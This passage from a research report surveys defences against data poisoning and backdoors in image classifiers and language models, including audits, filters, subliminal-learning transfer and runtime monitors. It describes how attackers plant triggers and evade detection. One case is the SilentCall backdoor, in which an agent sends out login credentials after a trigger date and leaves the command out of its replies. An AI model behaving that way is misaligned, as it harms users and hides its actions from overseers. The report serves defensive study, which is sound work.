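| Flips | Audit | Images deleted | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
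|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.47 | 99.73 |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94 | 0.97 |
| Truck to deer | Class averages | 2,981 | 92.23 | 0.20 |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.33 | 94.67 |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12 | 51.30 |
| Dog to cat | Class averages | 2,728 | 91.88 | 24.30 |

On the truck-to-deer flips, both audits almost completely removed the backdoor, but SPECTRE deleted a fifth of the dataset. The class-average audit deleted 6% and left a model almost as accurate as one trained on correct labels, which scored 92.57%. Dey and Islam chose the number of deletions without knowing how many labels had been flipped, by counting the images most of whose neighbours had a different label.

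The contrast is sharper when measured by clean images lost. To catch at least 90% of the truck-to-deer flips, the class-average audit had to delete 69 clean images, compared with 8,555 for SPECTRE, 8,630 for activation clustering and 11,145 for spectral signatures. For the dog-to-cat flips, the class-average audit had to delete 2,082 clean images and activation clustering 23,617. SPECTRE and spectral signatures did not reach 90% even after deleting half of every class.

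SPECTRE would do much better if the auditor already knew which class was poisoned. It could then catch 82.8% of the dog-to-cat flips while wrongly flagging 1,739 clean images, which is comparable to the class-average result. It might therefore still be useful to an auditor who suspects a particular class.

The public encoder was also faster, adding about 8% to the time needed to train the model once. SPECTRE needs a model trained on the suspect data before it can score anything, so auditing and then training takes two training runs.

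### Class pairs that look alike

Truck to deer was the easiest of the four class pairs that Dey and Islam tested. On the other three, the attack still succeeded about a quarter of the time after the class-average audit. The success rate fell from 99.4% to 24.6% for cars labelled as trucks, from 94.4% to 24.4% for cats labelled as dogs, and from 94.7% to 24.3% for dogs labelled as cats. Part of that 24.3% is ordinary confusion between dogs and cats.

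Some of these flips are hard to find because the pictures resemble the wrong class. The researchers counted the pictures in each source class for which at least half of the 20 nearest neighbours belonged to the target class. They found 265 dogs, 82 cats and 72 cars, but no trucks, for which the target class was deer. If one of those 265 dogs is relabelled as a cat, the neighbour test will not flag it.

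Counts of 72, 82 and 265 all led to about the same rate, so the counts did not predict how much of the attack would remain. At most, they distinguish pairs with no lookalikes from pairs with some, and only one of the four pairs had none. An auditor also could not compute the counts reliably, because the calculation uses the correct labels.

### Better detection, worse model

Dey and Islam tested whether the method with the best detection score produces the safest model. They deleted the same number of records with each method and retrained the model each time. The table shows the dog-to-cat results, all using DINOv2's features. The neighbour similarity score is a finer-grained version of neighbour disagreement. Average precision, another measure of detection, rises when more of the top-ranked records are really flipped.

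| Score | AUROC | Average precision | Attack success rate after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour disagreement | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6 |
| Neighbour similarity | 0.971 | 0.424 | 56.9 |
| Class averages | 0.951 | 0.673 | 23.0 |
| Class averages, trimmed | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7 |
| Confident learning | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3 |

The two neighbour scores had the highest AUROC but left more than twice as much of the attack in place as the class averages did. Confident learning also had a higher AUROC than the class averages but left the most in place.

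AUROC can mislead because it covers the whole ranking, while an audit deletes only the top of it. Suppose 10 of a dataset's 1,000 records are flipped. One detector ranks 40 clean records first and then all 10 flips, for an AUROC of 0.96. Another ranks nine flips first and puts the tenth in the middle, for an AUROC of 0.95. If the auditor deletes the top 20 records, the first detector removes no flips and the second removes nine.

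Average precision avoids this problem but still did not reliably predict the attack's success after retraining. On the truck-to-deer flips, neighbour disagreement and confident learning had similar average precision, at 0.614 and 0.584, but after retraining the attack succeeded 8.6% of the time with neighbour disagreement and 51.3% with confident learning. Some flips probably contribute more to the backdoor than others, so it matters which ones an audit misses. Smaller differences in the table are weaker evidence. The attack's success rate was 2.7 points lower with untrimmed class averages than with trimmed ones, which is about as much as results vary between training runs.

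An auditor therefore has to retrain the model to find out what an audit has achieved. If the trigger is unknown, the auditor can add records with a known trigger and flipped labels to a copy of the dataset, then test which audit removes that backdoor. The result may not carry over to an unknown attack.

The study used only one dataset of small images, four class pairs, one type of network, one working trigger and one poisoning rate. DINOv2 was also unusually well suited to the task, since labelling CIFAR-10 images by their nearest neighbours in its feature space is right 96.3% of the time. Medical scans or satellite pictures may not form such clear groups, and Dey and Islam did not test any. An attacker who knows which audit a buyer uses can also choose records that weaken it.

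### Starting from verified examples

For clean-label poisoning, where checking labels helps little, *SAGE* (published in October 2026) relies on a few records that an expert has already examined. Earlier methods of this kind often needed 100 to 1,000 verified clean records. SAGE's standard set for CIFAR-10 has only 22 records, with 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisoned ones.

With so few examples, any classifier trained to recognise poison would memorise them. SAGE therefore trains only an encoder, on a separate image collection called CIFAR-100, and then compares each suspect image with the 22 verified ones:

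g(i) = Σⱼ exp(τ·sᵢⱼ)·gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·sᵢⱼ).

Here sᵢⱼ is the similarity between suspect image i and verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 if the verified image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The result is the share of the total weight that falls on poisoned verified images, and SAGE deletes the suspect image if this share is at least one half. The number τ controls how strongly the most similar verified images dominate the result.

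Suppose τ is 13, and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisoned examples, 0.8 to the two clean examples of its class and 0.3 to the other 18. Each poisoned example gets about 3.7 times the weight of a clean example from that class, and the other 18 have almost no influence. The score is 0.78, so SAGE deletes the image.

The researchers first tested three attacks without a trigger, each designed to make the model misclassify one chosen image. They poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and repeated each test 20 times. SAGE deleted 769 to 995 images, including an average of 480 to 500 of the poisoned ones, so between a third and a half of the deleted images were clean. The audit reduced the attacks' success rate from 15% to 100% of trials to at most 5%.

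Results were weaker on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. SAGE found about half of the 250 poisoned images, and the attack success rate fell from 30% to 10%. With 20 trials, that is a drop from six successes to two, which could be due to chance.

The deletions may not explain all of the fall in attack success. In one test, Deep k-NN found an average of only 19 of the 500 poisoned images, yet the attack success rate fell from 75% to 10%. Clean accuracy also fell, from 94.9% to 89.7%. Deep k-NN had deleted only about 205 images, or 0.4% of the data, which should not lower accuracy by five points, so the models may have differed in some other way. Accuracy fell by about the same amount with SAGE in that test. The two attacks in which the victim reused an already trained network are better evidence for SAGE, because accuracy with SAGE fell by at most two points in those tests.

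SAGE also weakened, but did not remove, four clean-label backdoors that each poisoned 1% of the training images. It cut the success rate of Narcissus from 91.2% to 13.1%, and those of three versions of another attack from 90–94% to 27–46%. Activation clustering cut Narcissus further, to 4.3%, but had almost no effect on the other three. Another method, FLARE, cut all four success rates to about 10% or less, but its deletions reduced clean accuracy to around 50%, too low for the model to be useful.

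Finding the two poisoned examples may be the hardest step. At a poisoning rate of 1%, an auditor who recognised every poisoned image would have to inspect about 200 images to find two. *SAGE* cites an earlier study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of images with this kind of alteration. At that rate, the auditor would have to inspect around 1,400. Any poisoned image the auditor mistook for a clean one would become a false reference, and the researchers did not test how much harm that does. The method also depends on the remaining poison resembling the verified examples, so it could miss a second, different kind of attack in the same dataset.

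The clean examples should cover every class. When the researchers chose them at random rather than taking two from each class, SAGE deleted roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images instead of about 200.

### Unusual strings and words in text

Many early attacks on language models used rare strings as triggers. These strings make text harder to predict, so an auditor can search for them with perplexity, the measure of improbable text introduced earlier. *BhashaGuard* (2026), a study of poisoned Hindi text, flags text whose perplexity exceeds a chosen percentile of the perplexity of clean sentences. At the 95th percentile, the filter will flag 5% of clean text by design, which is 50,000 records in a clean dataset of a million.

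Garbled poisoned text is easy to catch this way or with a general quality filter. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), researchers inserted poisoned texts without trying to make them look natural, and an existing quality classifier rated all of them as low quality.

Removing individual odd words works less consistently. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ONION, which deletes words that make a text less predictable, on four question-answering datasets. With rare words as triggers, it reduced a backdoor's success rate from 84.6% to 5.9% on one dataset but left it above 90% on the other three. It also reduced accuracy on clean inputs by 11 to 17 percentage points. When the trigger was a biblical style of writing, with no odd word to delete, the attack still worked at least 92% of the time on every dataset.

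Fluent poison can pass a perplexity filter. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a threshold that removed 15% of poisoned reasoning texts also removed 18% of clean ones, so the filter was slightly worse than deleting texts at random. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports poison that was more predictable than clean text. On a set of tweets, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned inputs and 233 for clean ones, and a filter that flags high perplexity had an AUROC of 0.098.

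Training loss failed in the same direction in that study. After two passes through the data, the model had a lower loss on the poisoned answers than on the clean ones, and the AUROC was between zero and 0.03 on all three datasets. A value near zero means the scores separated the two groups almost perfectly but in the wrong order. An auditor should therefore look at records with unusually low perplexity or loss as well as those with unusually high values. Simple or repetitive text often has low values too, so the auditor should read these records before deleting any.

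Counting words across the whole dataset can reveal a trigger that looks harmless in any single record. The auditor divides each word's count in the suspect dataset by its count in a reference dataset of similar size and content. If a word appears 250 times in the suspect dataset and once in the reference, the auditor should read the records that contain it. Draganov and colleagues found that this comparison caught every record in a backdoor dataset marked by an odd word, with no false alarms. It caught nothing in a dataset about Israeli dishes, where the harmful effect depended on meaning rather than unusual words.

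If the text has class labels, the auditor can also look for words that nearly always occur with one label. Suppose half of the reviews are positive, but all 40 that mention a particular street are positive. The probability of that happening by chance is about one in a trillion (1 in 2⁴⁰). Open-ended prompts and answers have no class labels, so the auditor would have to look for phrases in the prompts that predict phrases in the answers, and test far more combinations.

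### Clusters in fine-tuning data

Several text filters extend the search for unusual clusters to language models. Zhao and colleagues compared three on fine-tuning data in which 10% of the records were poisoned, using four datasets and four kinds of trigger. The backdoor worked between 50% and 99.5% of the time without a filter, and at most 0.3% of the time with any of the three.

The filters differed more in which records they deleted. CUBE, which clusters the model's internal representations, caught at least 98% of the poisoned records, but only 19% to 55% of the records it flagged were poisoned. GraCeFul clusters gradients, the changes each record would make to the model's parameters in training. It deleted almost no clean records but missed about a tenth of the poisoned records on one dataset. The backdoor still failed there, so a filter doesn't always have to catch every poisoned record.

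Clustering has trouble when poison is either very rare or more common than clean data, because the smaller cluster may be too sparse to detect or may consist of clean records. GradSentry, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, scores each record separately instead. It breaks the gradient for the model's final layer into its 16 strongest directions and measures how evenly they share the total:

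H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16,

where p₁ to p₁₆ are the shares of the 16 directions. H is 0 if one direction accounts for everything and 1 if all 16 are equal. Poisoned records tend to have higher values, possibly because they teach the model both the ordinary task and the link to the trigger.

GradSentry flagged every poisoned record at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%, but on one dataset more than 40% of the records it flagged were clean. All the attacks planted the same behaviour, an invitation to click on a link at the end of an answer. That invitation is out of place in a short factual answer, so subtler changes might stand out less.

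### Near-copies

An attacker who needs hundreds of poisoned documents may produce them from a template, which leaves clusters of near-copies. Developers already search for duplicates because repeated text makes models worse, so an auditor can often use an existing tool to find these clusters.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical three-stage search for duplicate documents. First, a hash of each document identifies exact copies. MinHash then finds likely near-copies by splitting each document into short overlapping runs of tokens and comparing compact summaries of those runs. If two documents contain 100 distinct runs between them and share 80, about 80% of the entries in their summaries will match. Finally, the program counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other, and discards the lower-ranked document if the count is low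 enough.

Removing near-duplicates can weaken an unnoticed attack, since it might reduce 250 near-copies to one. But deleting them automatically also destroys evidence. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a process that keeps statistics on each cluster of near-copies, which would let an auditor look for clusters that are suddenly large or that come from a single supplier.

Most duplicates are not poison. In *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), removing exact and near-duplicates cut the training text by 11.6%, mainly because several of the sources drew on the same web crawl. Searching for duplicates also misses poison that repeats an idea in different words, like the technical notes in 50 styles that Hu and colleagues used to plant a harmful command. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) found that differently worded texts with the same meaning affect a capable model's training much as exact copies do. Comparing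 documents by meaning, as MobileLLM-R2's developers did, can group some of this reworded poison together, but it will also group many legitimate documents on the same subject.

### Review by a language model

A language model can read far more records than a person, and can judge what they mean. Draganov and colleagues had one model read 1,000 records, list any suspicious themes and check the rest of the dataset for them. It caught every record in the backdoor dataset marked by an odd word, but also flagged 6% of the others. When the researchers gave the model a full description of the attack, it caught every record in the dataset about Israeli dishes that word counts had missed, with no false alarms. All of these filters failed against the study's own, subtler poison.

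A real auditor seldom has a description of the attack. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a less favourable result for a reviewer given only general instructions. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned records with 5,040 harmless ones, then tested three programs that detect unusual text and a language model that judged each record's relevance, safety and respect for privacy. Most versions of these filters found none of the poisoned records.

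A reviewer can also judge a whole dataset instead of flagging single records. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested an AI agent that decides whether somebody has fine-tuned a model for a harmful purpose. When the agent could inspect only the training data, it detected 43.1% of attacks at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless cases, and 23.1% at a stricter threshold that wrongly flagged 1%. With more tools, including ones for questioning and testing the trained model, it detected 56.2% at the stricter threshold.

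## Whether manipulation can be told from ordinary data

Each search method in the last section relies on some difference between poisoned and honest records, such as unusual neighbours or a suspiciously common word, but such a difference may not exist. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger is just another feature of the data, and that an auditor cannot distinguish it from other features without making assumptions about honest data.

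### The argument against a universal detector

Khaddaj and colleagues pasted pictures of hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats without changing the labels. Models trained on the result tended to classify other things as cats when they had a hat on. But cats also wear hats in real photographs, so an honest collector could have gathered a similar dataset. Models can also have natural backdoors, which arise without any tampering. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to another animal makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer".

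A detector takes in a dataset and classifies it as "manipulated" or "honest". Suppose an attacker produces a dataset that an honest collector could also have produced, record for record. The detector has the same input in both cases, so it gives the same result and is wrong in one of them. If this holds for every manipulated dataset, no detector can always be right.

One premise is that the detector sees only the records. An auditor often knows more, such as who supplied them and what other sources say about the same population. The other premise is that an honest collector could have produced the same data. This is hard to deny, but it is also weak, because "could have" covers events that almost never happen. What an auditor needs is a comparison of probabilities:

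odds of manipulation after seeing the data = odds before × P(data | manipulated) / P(data | honest).

Suppose a file has 2,000 photographs of cats, 60 of them with hats. If 1% of ordinary cat photographs have hats, an unmanipulated file of that size should contain about 20, give or take 9. Sixty is far outside that range, so the auditor has good reason to investigate. An auditor who doesn't know how common hats are in ordinary cat photographs can't tell whether 60 is unusual.

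The same point can be put as a limit on any detector. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that honest collection and manipulation give to any set of possible datasets. Then

false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − d.

If the two processes produce the same datasets equally often, d is zero and the best detector does no better than chance. If d is 0.9, the two error rates could add up to as little as 0.1. Detection can therefore work in some cases, but nobody can know how well a detector works without knowing something about honest data. Khaddaj and colleagues similarly conclude that every defence against backdoors makes assumptions, whether or not its designers state them.

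### What existing methods assume

They sort earlier defences by the assumption each one needs, and give a way in which each assumption can fail.

| Assumption | Methods that use it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned records lie apart from clean ones in feature space | Searches for clusters and outliers | The attacker knows the method and designs records that blend in |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | Searches for that form | The trigger is large but looks natural, like a hat |
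| Training on poisoned records does not improve accuracy on clean ones | Removal of records that do not help the model learn the rest | The poisoned records have correct labels and are useful examples |
| Every feature the model needs occurs in more records than the attacker can change | Training methods that provably withstand a few changed records | Some useful features are rare, so the guarantee covers few poisoned records or costs accuracy |

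Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on records with some feature when exactly k of its training records have that feature. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

which is the improvement from one more such record. A backdoor that works must take g from a low value to a high one, so its strength has to be large somewhere along the way. One more picture with grass in it, by contrast, changes a model very little.

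They defend the assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature by arguing that if some honest feature were stronger, an attacker could do more by exploiting it, and the auditor would have no reason to remove the trigger first. This is sensible if the aim is to protect the model. But a search for strong features finds what an attacker could use, whether or not anybody planted it, so finding one doesn't by itself show that the data was manipulated.

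To test the idea, they poisoned CIFAR-10 in eight ways and trained 100,000 small models for each, every one on a random half of the data. The strength of the trigger, calculated from the known poisoned images, separated those images from the others with an AUROC of at least 0.97 in seven cases and 0.61 in the eighth. Five percent of the eighth dataset was poisoned, so a random half still contained many poisoned images and adding one more made no difference. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 0.99.

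An auditor does not know which images are poisoned and has to search for them. The team's search was less exact, with AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.96, but still useful. Deleting the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% in the heavily poisoned case) and retraining raised accuracy on triggered images from 11–76% to 83–85%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. This version of the method needs 100,000 training runs, which rules it out for large models.

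### What a trusted reference adds

Many defences assume that the auditor has some data known to be clean. *SCR* (2026) proposes a detector for a defender who has a small set of clean, labelled records but doesn't know the trigger, the target or even whether anyone has poisoned the data.

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, proved that with such a reference, a trigger that works also gives itself away. Their test takes one input and works out which labels are plausible according to each dataset. A label is plausible if more than a small share ε of the dataset's records fit their own labels at least as badly as the input fits this one. For a stop sign with a trigger on it, the clean data might allow only "stop" and the poisoned data only "speed limit". If both datasets are independent, honest samples of the same population,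 the chance that they have no plausible label in common is at most

1 − (1 − ε)²,

or about 10% when ε is 0.05. An effective attack forces this disagreement on the inputs where it works, so the auditor should see it far more often than honest data would allow.

This does not contradict Khaddaj and colleagues, since the clean reference is itself a demanding assumption about honest data. In the experiments, the reference was the original training set before the researchers poisoned it. That suits an organisation whose once-clean data feed may have changed, but the buyer of an inherited dataset has no earlier copy. An honest dataset can also differ from the reference because it comes from a different population, like the X-rays from two hospitals in Zech's study. If the reference contains the same poison as the suspect data, the test will not detect it. The proof covers only data with a fixed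 list of labels, which excludes most text used to train language models.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the rule for what counts as a trigger enters training only through the labels, attackers cannot use cryptography to ensure that only they could ever work it out. Training that can teach a model the rule from labelled examples can also teach it to a defender, who needs no more examples than the attacker used. But the defender first has to obtain representative inputs with and without the trigger, perhaps after an incident. Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a trigger rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists, so the result is little help to an auditor who has no triggered examples.

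### Preferences that no record mentions

A trigger such as a hat is visible in a photograph, but training data can also influence a model without a visible sign in any record. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. For example, they instructed a teacher model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers came to prefer owls too.

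Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, explain that this happens when teacher and student start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues proved that one small enough step of training on text the teacher generates, on any subject, then moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. The effect almost vanished when the two models came from different families, so a buyer could have avoided it by training a model unrelated to the one that generated the data.

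Draganov and colleagues removed that protection with Phantom Transfer, the attack in which a model told to admire something answers everyday requests briefly. Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered the 52,000 requests in Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, for four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom. Two filters then removed every answer with a detectable link to the target. The remaining answers looked like ordinary short answers, such as "59°" for a temperature conversion.

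The team trained four students, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, and asked each one 50 questions about its favourite person, country or religion. On average, the students named the target in 51% of their answers when Gemma 3 was the teacher and in 37% when GPT-4.1 was. In a control, the same students were trained on answers from teachers that had no instruction to admire anything, and each named a target at most 2% of the time. The attack had almost no effect on any student when the teacher was GPT-4.1 instructed to love Stalin, perhaps because the model refused the role.

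### Eleven defences

The researchers then tried to clean the data before training. The table shows results for six treatments of the datasets from Gemma 3, averaged over the four targets and four students.

| Treatment | Answers naming the target (%) |
|---|---|
| Removing 10% of records at random | 55.7 |
| Removing records with unusually common words, compared with ordinary Alpaca answers | 51.6 |
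| The same, compared with a clean version of the poisoned dataset | 52.8 |
| Review by a language model with general instructions | 53.3 |
| Review by a language model told the target and how the attack works | 47.7 |
| Rewriting every answer with another model | 35.9 |

Random removal is a control, so the study tested ten actual defences. The word counts and reviewers flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned records, about as many as in clean data. The fully informed reviewer did find some real traces. It removed a list of party supplies that included "bin liners" from the pro-British data, but most records contained nothing of the kind. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. That seems too harsh for rewriting, which cut the average by about a third but still left a strong effect.

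The other five defences were tested only on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four of them were activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and a general search for outliers. After these, the student still named the target 30% to 82% of the time. The fifth was a classifier trained on real poisoned records for the same four targets, which no actual defender would have. It stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time.

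The failure of the clustering and outlier methods is not very surprising, because every record in these experiments was poisoned and there was no clean majority to compare the poisoned records with. The study is strong evidence that checking records one at a time doesn't work on a wholly poisoned dataset, but weaker evidence about a dataset with a small poisoned part. A partly poisoned dataset may also be less dangerous, because the effect depended on the share of poisoned records. An organisation could still realistically face a wholly poisoned dataset if it buys an entire fine-tuning set written by somebody else's model.

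An attacker would also find the results hard to predict. For a revised version of the paper, the researchers trained three more models on 20,000 records for each of two targets. The Reagan data worked 6% of the time on Gemma 4, 74% on Llama 3.1 and 96% on Qwen3, while the Catholicism data worked 38%, 40% and 12% of the time, respectively. Models trained on clean data never named either target. The researchers did not test whether human readers would notice a pattern. Direct questions to the trained models often revealed that something was wrong.

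Nobody has established how the preference transfers. Models from different companies may learn similar associations from similar pretraining text, such as those between certain turns of phrase and Britain. That would explain why rewriting weakens the attack without stopping it, and why more of the preference transfers when requests leave more room for style.

### Evidence spread over a whole dataset

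Evidence of manipulation that is too weak to detect in one record may be clear across thousands. Suppose an expression appears in 1% of ordinary answers and 1.5% of answers from a teacher with a hidden preference. Finding it in one answer multiplies the odds of manipulation by only 1.5. In 20,000 answers, it should appear about 200 times if the answers are ordinary and 300 times if they come from the manipulated teacher. Chance alone would seldom move the ordinary count more than 28 away from 200.

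Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, applied this idea to meaning instead of single expressions. They represented the meaning of each answer as a set of features, subtracted the features of a clean model's answer to the same request, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then searched a large vocabulary of topics for the 20 closest to this average.

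When the model that wrote the data was known and a clean version of it served as the reference, a topic related to the hidden preference appeared among the 20 in 97% of cases. Topics related to one of the other preferences in the study appeared 7% of the time. With other models as the reference, which is more realistic, the figures were 57% and 11%. The correlation between the method's answers and the truth fell from 0.83 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The task is difficult partly because each teacher model expresses the same preference differently. In one comparison, the words closest to GPT-4.1's pro-British data included "telly" and "bloke", while those for Gemma 3 included "antiques" and "vintage".

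The method often finds only the general area, such as religion instead of Catholicism, and it cannot distinguish praise from criticism. Jürß and Liò tested it on datasets that were entirely poisoned and had one hidden preference each. Even a clean dataset has 20 closest topics, so an auditor would need to know what a clean dataset's list looks like before treating another list as suspicious.

For subliminal learning within one model family, Egan and colleagues look for the hidden preference in the student's parameters. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare the resulting changes. For any direction in which the parameters might move, they measure inconsistency as

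ρ = (variance of the movement across datasets) / (average movement)².

An auditor can measure how consistently different datasets move a model in a given direction using ρ, the variance of the movements divided by their squared mean. If three datasets move the model by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in one direction, ρ is about 0.007. If they move it by 1, 5 and 9 in another, ρ is 0.43. A preference that appears in everything the teacher model writes should have a low ρ, while skills such as coding should have a higher one because different datasets exercise them to different degrees. The auditor then exaggerates the most consistent movement and reads the model's answers. In tests with animal preferences, the exaggerated model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions.

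This method requires no guess about the preference, but it needs several varied datasets from the same teacher. It can also mislead, because the calculation always returns some direction, even if the teacher had no hidden preference. If the preference were useful for the tasks, the method might not separate it from them.

### The same record with different intentions

Even a perfect detector of harmful records would not reveal why somebody made them. Egan and colleagues describe a politically biased model whose owner uses it to write code or mathematical solutions for training other models. The bias could pass to those models without anyone intending it, and the records would have the same effect if the owner had planned it.

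Some people poison data to protect it. *Winter Soldier* presents a method that lets the owner of a text collection check whether a company has trained a model on it. The owner adds specially prepared texts that teach the model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the collection. To check a model, the owner enters the prompt and looks at the most likely tokens at each step. In a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a randomly chosen token has a 20 in 49,136 chance of being among the top 20. The probability that this happens for all five tokens of a secret response is therefore

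(20 / 49,136)⁵ ≈ 10⁻¹⁷.

In the experiments, fewer than 0.005% of the training tokens were enough for near-certain identification, and the models did no worse on standard tests. The owner's mark is technically a backdoor, so an auditor who found the prepared texts would have good reason to suspect an attack.

Other owners want to make their data useless for training. In *TextCloak*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) rewrite text so that people can still read and use it but models fine-tuned on it perform poorly. They report that this consistently impaired training across six datasets and nine language models. In their threat model, the attacker is the company that trains without permission, and the defender is the person who poisons the data. An artist who alters pictures before posting them, as a protest against unauthorised training, would be doing something similar. The effect on anyone who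 trains on the data is the same as that of availability poisoning.

### Evidence about intent

The source of suspicious records can rule out chance. Suppose labellers on a project normally get 3% of labels wrong, and one of them has 120 errors in 2,000 records. The expected number is 60, with a standard deviation of about 8, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the labeller could plausibly have been careless or misunderstood the labelling rule. A cluster of bad records with the same upload date could also come from either an attacker or a faulty script that ran that day.

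The pattern of the errors can help distinguish manipulation from accident. A faulty script should affect every record that passed through it, including those nobody would gain from changing. A labeller who misread the rule should make the same mistake on all similar cases. If 110 of 120 errors mark spam from a single sender as legitimate, while the labeller handled near-identical spam from other senders correctly, a faulty script and a misread rule both become much less likely explanations. The buyer can test this further by giving the labeller new messages from that sender alongside similar ones from other senders.

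Tracing records to a supplier does not prove that the supplier altered them, since even an honest supplier can pass on poisoned data. The best way to narrow down who altered them is to check the supplier's log of who changed what, and when.

The result will often remain uncertain. Suppose a buyer believes that one supplier in 1,000 manipulates its data, and finds a pattern that is 100 times as likely from a manipulator as from an honest supplier. The probability of manipulation rises from 0.1% to about 9%. That is too low to accuse the supplier, but high enough to justify removing the 120 suspect records or having someone else relabel them. Either step costs little and improves the data even if the errors were innocent. Relabelling is better if the records are the only ones about a small subgroup, because deletion would remove that subgroup from the data.

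Intent affects how far the buyer should look. A careless labeller's mistakes probably resemble one another, so correcting that type of error may be enough. Someone who planted one kind of poison may have planted another that the audit missed, so the buyer should consider setting aside everything from that source. If the records are an owner's mark or a protective rewrite, the buyer should find out whether it has permission to use the data.

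## Testing the trained model and limiting the harm

An organisation that finds nothing suspicious in a dataset can still look for problems in the model it trains. Standard benchmarks are poor at revealing backdoors because, like the clean accuracy tests described in the first section, they measure average behaviour on inputs that seldom contain the trigger.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with SilentCall, the backdoor that makes an agent send out login credentials once the date reaches a chosen year. They compared poisoned models of 4 and 8 billion parameters with controls fine-tuned only on the clean half of the data. On a test of truthfulness, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of its control. On a test of whether models refuse harmless requests, the poisoned models did better than the controls. The only sizeable gap was on a test of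 social bias, at one model size, and may have been due to chance. Yet the backdoor worked on at least 99.6% of triggered requests.

Reading the agent's replies would not have helped either. At the most predictable sampling setting, no reply mentioned the hidden command. When the original model was given the same command and its result, it mentioned them in more than 90% of its replies. The poisoned training conversations added a command but kept the original replies, which didn't mention it, so the models learned to leave it out. The attacker in this study publishes the finished model, but fine-tuning on the poisoned records was enough to plant the backdoor, so a data supplier could plant one too.

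### Watching what the model does

A hidden command can't do harm until it appears among the agent's actions, so Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before it runs. A small classifier, trained on 11,671 other commands, rates each command the agent issues as safe, worrying or critical. If the rating is critical, a language model is used to check the surrounding conversation for a user request that justifies the command.

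On 10,007 commands, the classifier alone caught every malicious one but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. Adding a 2-billion-parameter judge cut the false alarm rate to 1.73% while still catching every malicious command, and added an average of about half a second per command. At that rate, an agent that issues 1,000 legitimate commands a day would still set off about 17 false alarms. A smaller judge let two malicious commands through. All the malicious commands were the same, so the perfect detection rate shows that the monitor caught that command consistently but doesn't show whether it would catch other attacks.

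A monitor can also read a model's internal state. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple classifiers detected that a model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. Some worked without any example of the trigger. An attacker who controls training could train a model to evade a known classifier, but this would be harder for an attacker who supplies only data.

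### Sampling unlikely answers

Another of Pallakonda and colleagues' methods can expose a backdoor before the model goes into use. A language model gives each possible next token a score z and chooses it with a probability proportional to

exp(z / T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. Raising T from 1 to 2 replaces the ratio between two tokens' probabilities with its square root. A token that was 10,000 times less likely than the favourite becomes only 100 times less likely, so behaviour that the model normally suppresses is more likely to appear.

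At a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most likely token, the poisoned models issued the hidden command on at most 0.6% of requests without the trigger. At a temperature of 2, the rate was between 2.1% and 4.1%. The controls never issued it in 12,000 attempts. At a rate of 2.1%, an auditor would need about 140 sampled answers for a 95% chance of seeing the command.

The researchers knew which command to look for, but an auditor would have to recognise an unfamiliar one among the strange output that high temperatures tend to produce. The monitor's classifier might do this, but Pallakonda and colleagues did not test the combination. The method also suits a conspicuous command better than a slight preference for one company's products, because the preference would look like an ordinary answer.

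### Reconstructing the trigger

Ordinary testing becomes useful again if an auditor can work out the trigger, add it to inputs and measure the attack success rate. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to find the trigger in image classifiers. For each class, a program searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that class to any image. In a clean model, these patterns have to be fairly large, but in a backdoored model, the pattern for the attacker's class can be as small as the trigger. If nine of ten patterns cover about 100 pixels each and the tenth covers only 9, the tenth is probably close to a planted trigger.

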